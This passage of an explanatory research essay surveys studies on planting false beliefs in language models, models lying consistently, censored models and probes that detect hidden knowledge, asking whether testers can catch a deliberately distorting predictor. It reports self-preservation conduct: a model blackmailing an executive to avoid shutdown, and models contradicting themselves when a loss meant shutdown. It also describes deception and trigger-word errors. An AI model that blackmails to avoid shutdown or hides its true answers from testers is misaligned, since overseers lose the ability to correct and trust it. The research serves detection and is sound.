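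The model's answers often reflect the consequences of a false fact too. One tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model was asked to plan a trip suited to the altitude or to give the capital's height above sea level. For most kinds of fact, the model reasoned from the tag on causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models finetuned on that one fact. It did worse on practical tasks, where it more often mentioned the prompt.

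Its beliefs were also weaker when challenged. In one test, a user disputed the model's answer twice, citing authoritative references the second time. The original model kept the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag, which raised the figure to 55%. Models finetuned on a single fact kept it more often, and egregious facts were again harder to maintain.

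Results from a larger model call for caution about the main result. After the same kind of training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the supplied fact about 90% of the time, but the share of cases in which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. The reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether the beliefs are real either, since it may only teach a model to stop mentioning where a fact came from.

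The test for hidden disbelief used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten strongest. Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, against 0.007 for a true fact. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. But the training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Part of the change may therefore be a general loss of scepticism rather than belief in the particular fact.

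The tag switches the model between the true account and a false one, but the researchers had to train this switch too. They added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one, and trained the model to answer these as the original would. They also needed a low learning rate, because at higher rates the model came to act on the false facts even without a tag. A distorter would need a less obvious switch, such as recognising that a plant's closure is at stake. The earlier experiments with bad medical advice suggest that a model learns a switch like that less easily than a broad change.

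### Damage to other knowledge

Finetuning on a false fact can also change answers that are logically unrelated to it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such effect reality drift, in which a model starts to treat invented things as real. They asked models whether various people, companies and substances were real or fictional, and measured how much higher the average probability of "real" was for things that exist than for things they had made up. In Qwen3-14B the difference was 87 percentage points before finetuning, and averaged 67 points after ordinary synthetic document finetuning on each of five false facts. The model's average score on tests of general ability also fell, from 79 to 64.

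The effect was stronger when they used documents to implant hidden habits, such as promoting the model's own abilities. The same model then gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Sutradhar and Roger repeated the test on 25 models, each finetuned on one fact. On average, these models gave invented things a 34% chance of being real, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Their prompt-conditioned model gave 12%, so training one model on many facts at once seems to do less harm than a separate run for each.

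In the forum post's experiments, finetuning on false facts also reduced the separation between plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger Llama model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But finetuning on a set of mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so unfamiliar training text may explain part of the drop.

Some traces directly reveal the planted subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can identify what a model was finetuned on by comparing its internal activity before and after finetuning. Slocum and colleagues found that their models tended to bring up the planted fact when answering distantly related questions, and often named it when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Mixing in web pages and marking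 the synthetic documents reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it.

Side effects like these may come from the way researchers implant facts, so a tester may not be able to rely on them to catch a distorter whose answers never contradict one another. Researchers usually finetune a finished chat model on text that looks nothing like a chat. Nutter and colleagues instead trained an earlier version of the model, from before the chat training, on the false documents and then added the resulting change in parameters to the finished model. This implanted the false facts somewhat less strongly, with a belief score of 82 instead of 93, but kept the difference between real and made-up things at 80 points and general ability at 78. The weaker belief doesn't explain the improvement, because when they stopped ordinary finetuning early, the model had a belief score of 84 but a difference of only 60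 points.

They also trained a model on documents describing a concern for animal welfare before giving it chat training, and it showed almost no reality drift. A distortion that formed while a predictor was first learning about the world, as it would under the design of Bengio and colleagues, might therefore cause little of this damage.

### Agreement with a false fact and coherence

Most of these tests measure whether a response fits the false fact better than the true one, so a response can pass and still contradict itself. Slocum and colleagues had a language model judge which fact each response fit better, and discarded ambiguous responses. Sutradhar and Roger used a similar judge.

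Two of the responses that Sutradhar and Roger print as examples of successful belief contradict themselves. In one, a model accepts that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked why the company says it began in California in 1976, it invents a 2006 rebranding, but then mentions that a designer drew the logo in 1977 for "the original Apple Computer". In the other, a model predicts that a boundary deep in the Earth will sink by 1.2 kilometres per thousand years, but concludes that it will sink by the same distance in the next century. Small models often make such mistakes without any planted fact, so the false beliefs may not be the cause. But if a judge counts these responses as successes, its verdicts can't establish that a false account is consistent.

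Sutradhar and Roger found a more direct reason for doubt when they tried to train one model to imitate many others, each finetuned on its own false fact. Most of those finetuned models could not support an internally consistent account of a world in which their fact was true. None of these researchers asked a finetuned model for several linked probabilities in separate calls, as Potash did with unaltered models. So no one has measured how much contradiction an implanted belief adds to a model's ordinary error, or whether it would exceed a tester's tolerance.

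These models also had no reason to deceive anyone, since the finetuning aimed to make them sincerely mistaken. Sutradhar and Roger did try writing a goal into the tag, in a simulated office where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With no added goal, their 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 trials. An instruction in the ordinary prompt to put results before ethics raised this to 23, but the same goal in the tag, worded as a fact about the model's character, raised it only to 14. In this small test, training a model to adopt whatever facts it was given did not make it adopt goals as readily.

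## Do language models and people who lie stay consistent?

A model finetuned on false documents is mistaken rather than lying, so it has no true answer that conflicts with its false one. A model that distorts its answers gives a false answer while retaining the true one, and it might reveal the true one when a tester rewords the question, repeats it, or asks about something that depends on the answer. Researchers have looked for such inconsistencies in models that they told to lie or gave a reason to lie, and in commercial models whose developers trained them to avoid the truth about certain subjects.

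### Lying on instruction

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) gave several models 600 questions, divided equally between trivia, translation and mathematics. They instructed the models to mislead the user, keep track of their false claims and stay consistent. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the same model had answered correctly without these instructions.

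After each deceptive answer, the researchers gave an unrelated task as a distraction and then asked a follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up was the original question reworded. For translation and mathematics, another model wrote a question that built on the false answer, so the liar had to work out what would follow from it. The last column of the table gives the share of all first lies that were followed by a second false answer consistent with the first.

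| Model and place of the instruction | First lies | False again at the follow-up | Of those, consistent with the first lie | Share of first lies kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 383 | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 | 81% | 87% | 71% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 | 47% | 60% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 | 7% | 47% | 3% |
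| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 | 8% | 52% | 4% |

Even the best liars failed to maintain about three in ten lies after one follow-up question. If o1 had the same, independent chance of failing at each question, it would maintain only about 22% of its lies through four questions. The true figure is probably higher, because a lie maintained through one question is likely to be easier to maintain through the next.

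Gemini and Llama mostly failed by not telling a second lie, rather than by telling one that clashed with the first. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to both recall the instruction to deceive and rework their earlier answer to fit it. A distorter whose goal was stored in its parameters might not lose track of it so easily, so these two models' results are better evidence of how well models follow instructions than of how difficult it is to lie.

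All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Each model could also see its first lie when it answered the follow-up. The experiment therefore tested whether models can improvise from a transcript, whereas a stateless predictor would have to produce matching lies in separate queries without seeing its other answers.

A contradiction also does little to expose a liar if nobody notices it. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which people question two AI agents, one of which may lie. In 64.8% of sessions, players asked both agents many near-identical questions, which seems a sensible way to expose a liar. But the average overlap between the two sets of questions was not significantly higher in sessions where the player judged correctly (0.56) than in the others (0.52). Players who accused an agent directly were correct less often than those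 who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%). These results are only correlations, and they come from people reading conversations. Software that compares numerical answers could be much more sensitive to contradictions.

### One secret in several conversations

A stricter test is to copy a conversation at some point and ask each copy a different question. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the game twenty questions. The model chose an object from a short list, such as four fruits, and answered general questions about it. The researchers then copied the game once for each object that still fitted the answers, and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that kept to its choice would say yes in exactly one copy.

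None of the three models denied every object when the prompt contained only the rules. When the prompt added that a yes would lose the game, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every object in 1.28% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 0.32%. When it added that the model would be shut down if it lost, the figures rose to 26.72% and 42.00%. GPT-4o never denied every object. The games were not very independent, since they came from ten lists in every possible order, and two-fifths of the games used the same five planets.

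The model probably hadn't forgotten its chosen object, because it had to write it down at every turn, in a field separate from its reply. It needed to lie only in the copy that named this object. Each denial was believable on its own, and the contradiction appeared only when someone compared the copies.

However, the model could not achieve this goal with consistent answers. One of the objects had to be the right one, so any consistent set of answers included a yes, which would lose the game in that copy. The valve's distorter has an easier task, because it can report 0.08 for an accident and still find other answers that fit. The experiment shows that some models will contradict themselves across conversations when a goal requires it, and that separate questioning can catch them. It doesn't show that they would fail to stay consistent if they could reach the goal that way.

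Models can also contradict themselves in such games without any motive to deceive. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), the model hosts hangman or plays a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. Chat systems commonly discard a model's private reasoning after each turn, so a host that chooses a word there has no record of it by the next guess.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that a Hangman host that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both that the word stays secret and that its replies fit one fixed word. Suppose the board shows _AKE, and CAKE and LAKE are still possible. If the player guesses C, a host that chose CAKE must reveal the letter, and a host that chose LAKE must not. The public conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that sees nothing else can't base its reply on the word it originally chose.

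The researchers tested four models over 50 games for each combination of model and task. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked the model to reveal its secret in one copy, and asked it about that secret and four alternatives in other copies. To count as consistent, a model had to confirm its own secret, reject the alternatives, and not have given the secret away earlier. The researchers then repeated the test with private notes that the model rewrote at every turn.

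| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, private notes | Diagnosis, no notes | Diagnosis, private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The notes were typically under 100 tokens, so remembering one secret takes little memory. Working out everything that follows from it can still be hard, as the lower scores for diagnosis suggest. When GPT-OSS 20B had no notes, it usually denied every candidate, the same pattern that Marioriyad and colleagues count as deception. A tester who saw only the denials couldn't tell a liar from a model that had lost its secret.

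The impossibility proof concerns a secret that the model picks during the conversation, so it does not rule out a consistent stateless distorter whose secret is fixed in advance. A host that always used the word CAKE would need no record of its choice, because the word would be part of the function that produces its replies. A predictor that has learned to understate one particular risk also has a fixed secret. The proof does limit a distorter that chooses a new false story for each user, because it could not recover its choice across separate queries unless something in their context determined it.

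### How easily deceptive answers flip

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that favours deception keeps doing so after small disturbances. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

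The researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the network's internal activity while it reasoned. In each case, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse. Noise had to build up over many steps to have this effect; adding it once, before an immediate answer, mostly made no difference.

To see why, they looked at the internal states that produced the answers. They took pairs of reasoning passages that had ended in the same choice, often about different dilemmas, and recorded the network's state just before each answer. For each pair, they then moved from one state to the other in small steps and checked whether the probability of that choice stayed above 0.5 throughout. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which it did, first with no noise and then with the same relative amount of noise for every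 model.

| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs, with noise | Deceptive pairs, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller and more broken-up regions of a network's internal space. The effect is large in Olmo, moderate in the bigger Gemma model, and slight in the other two models, so it may depend heavily on how developers trained each model.

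Part of the difference in flipping could arise because the rarer answer tends to look less stable, and the models preferred honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered at once. Suppose a model always chooses honesty in 70 dilemmas out of 100 and is evenly split on the other 30. The first round produces about 85 honest answers and 15 deceptive ones. In a second round, half of the deceptive answers flip but only about 9% of the honest ones do, even if deception is not inherently less stable.

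This objection applies less to the comparison of internal states, because it starts from answers the model has already settled on. It also applies less to a further test, in which the researchers took equal numbers of cases where reasoning had moved a model towards honesty and towards deception, and checked which option the model favoured after each sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, the stretches where the model favoured deception were shorter than those where it favoured honesty.

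Reading the reasoning was much less informative. The researchers asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict the final choice from reasoning cut off just before revealing it. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest, but only about 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Before a deceptive choice, the reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons. This is discouraging for testers who hope written explanations will expose a distortion.

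These dilemmas still differ greatly from a distorted forecast. The models recommended that someone deceive, but didn't have to assert anything false themselves. Also, if a predictor always gives the same answer to the same query, repeating the query reveals nothing new, so the tester would have to reword it. Rewording might expose a distortion tied to particular phrases, but it would do little to expose a changed belief that affects the answer to every version of the question.

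### Censored models as distorters

Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects or give false answers about them, so researchers can study distortion that wasn't created for an experiment. These models differ from a goal-directed predictor because the goal belongs to the developers or the government, and the false answers are sentences rather than probabilities. But the models are widely used and often have the true information. Censoring selected subjects also resembles a local patch, so researchers can use these models to test how well such a patch holds up.

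*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs, and checked their answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Asked each question ten times, the smaller Qwen model got 26% of the facts right. After finetuning on examples of general honesty that had nothing to do with these subjects, it got 73% right. The finetuning can't have taught it those facts, so it must already have had them.

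Two simpler methods also worked. One left out the usual chat formatting and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. The other placed 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Both greatly increased the number of true facts from three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method removed every falsehood. Unrelated chat examples also helped, so a full context may weaken the censorship whatever it contains.

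The most useful result for a tester is that the censored models checked their own answers nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which is uncensored. The researchers showed a model one of its responses as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. A tester can therefore get a false statement from one query and a judgment that it is false from another, without knowing the truth beforehand. Censorship apparently affects how the models answer sensitive questions much more than how they judge answers presented as someone else's.

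How the tester asks matters. When the researchers asked a model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, the larger Qwen model wrongly confessed more often. The smaller one confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. The accuracy figures also exclude responses that different measures of honesty rated inconsistently, and these are probably the hardest to judge.

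The choice of questions probably makes the censorship look less stable than it is. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, preferring ones it sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused. This suits a study of hidden knowledge, but it means that some questions were chosen partly because the model answered them inconsistently.

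Rewording a question has sometimes been enough to change a model's answer. In a test reported on Simon Willison's weblog, Qwen 2, an older model, was asked about the political status of Taiwan and answered that Taiwan had never been a country and was an inseparable part of China. When asked simply to describe Taiwan, it said Taiwan had been a self-governed entity since 1949. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a territory can govern itself without being a country, but they would give a reader very different impressions.

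Changing the language is a less dependable test. Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 subjects to three Chinese chatbots. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. Answers can also differ between languages when no developer has trained a model to censor them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that Chinese state media in the training data can influence models' answers. A tester who treated every difference between languages as deliberate distortion would misjudge these models.

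Some of the censorship looks more like a general rule than a collection of altered facts. China Media Project (2026) used a technique that makes a model's reasoning visible and found that a Qwen3 model's reasoning included instructions to itself to stay positive, emphasise China's achievements and avoid criticism. Like a shared shift, a rule of this kind can handle questions nobody anticipated. But it controls an answer's tone and which facts it includes, and doesn't determine what else would have to be true if the official account were true.

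The rule also seems to spread beyond its intended subjects. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, describes a 2025 study that found Communist Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers in both political and nonpolitical contexts. This resembles the finetuning experiments in which the effects of bad medical advice spread to other subjects. Such spread gives the tester more places to look, although a slogan in the wrong place reveals a bias without contradicting anything.

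DeepSeek's written reasoning can contradict its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the reasoning can help recover information missing from the final answer. The developers could presumably hide the reasoning or train it to match the answers.

These failures are good evidence that other questions can still elicit the truth after the answers to selected questions have been changed. They are weaker evidence about a distorter that has to pass consistency tests. Censorship only has to stop ordinary users from getting unwelcome answers, and a model can do that even if it contradicts itself when an expert questions it. Training that also penalised such contradictions might produce much more consistent false answers. Casademunt and colleagues also didn't ask for linked probabilities, so their results show how often questioning reveals the truth, but not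 how far the false answers are from coherence.

### Models that err when a name appears

Experimenters can build a much cleaner switch between true and false answers than censorship provides. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers finetuned models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The name has no logical connection to the answers, so it only signals which answer to give.

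The researchers then trained linear probes to read the truth from the models' internal activity. The probes usually found the correct answer regardless of what the model output, especially in the middle layers of the network. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. If the gap ran from 0.2 to 0.9, for instance, recovering 89% would mean a score of about 0.82.

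A second method looked for unusual internal activity instead of reading the truth, and distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Neither method needs contradictions between answers, so both could in principle expose a distorter whose answers were perfectly consistent. Both require access to the network's internals, and the probes must be trained on examples with known answers.

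The results also suggest that a model needs little extra capacity to hold two accounts. If the correct answer is still present in the network's middle layers when "Bob" appears, the model may be working out the truth as usual and changing it afterwards, which is how the tilt works. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it to produce the false answer.

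Keyword models may be unusually easy to inspect, because finetuning them on one artificial habit can leave an obvious mark. Casademunt and colleagues raise this concern about models built to deceive, and partly address it by testing probes on their censored models. They trained the probes on unrelated statements, half with an instruction to be truthful and half with an instruction to be untruthful. The probes detected false answers about as well as asking the model in the smaller Qwen model, but did worse in the larger one. So probes can still detect false answers after commercial training, though less reliably.

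### Why human liars are a weak guide

The idea that consistent lying takes effort comes largely from experience with people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which people became more honest under time pressure, suggesting that lying takes longer than telling the truth. They also cite brain imaging by Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton that linked deception to greater activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. In the dilemmas Yuan and colleagues gave them, language models showed the opposite pattern, becoming more honest when they had to reason before choosing.

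Most of this human evidence concerns the choice to lie, not the work of keeping a lie consistent. Someone who hesitates may be torn over whether to lie, and extra brain activity could reflect that conflict even if the lie is a single word. Response times are also a weak test for lying, because honest people slow down when a question is difficult or unexpected. Even a large difference between liars and truth-tellers in a laboratory would not show how much of it came from keeping the story consistent.

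A person who lies has to hold back the truth, remember what they told to whom, and invent missing details while the questioner waits. A stateless predictor that learned its false story in training has nothing to remember or invent during questioning, and lying needn't slow it down.

Liars can't prepare for every question, so interviewers sometimes ask ones they are unlikely to have expected. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together may agree on what they ate but not on who arrived first. The same method should catch a network that has memorised separate false answers, but not one that calculates every answer from one changed belief.
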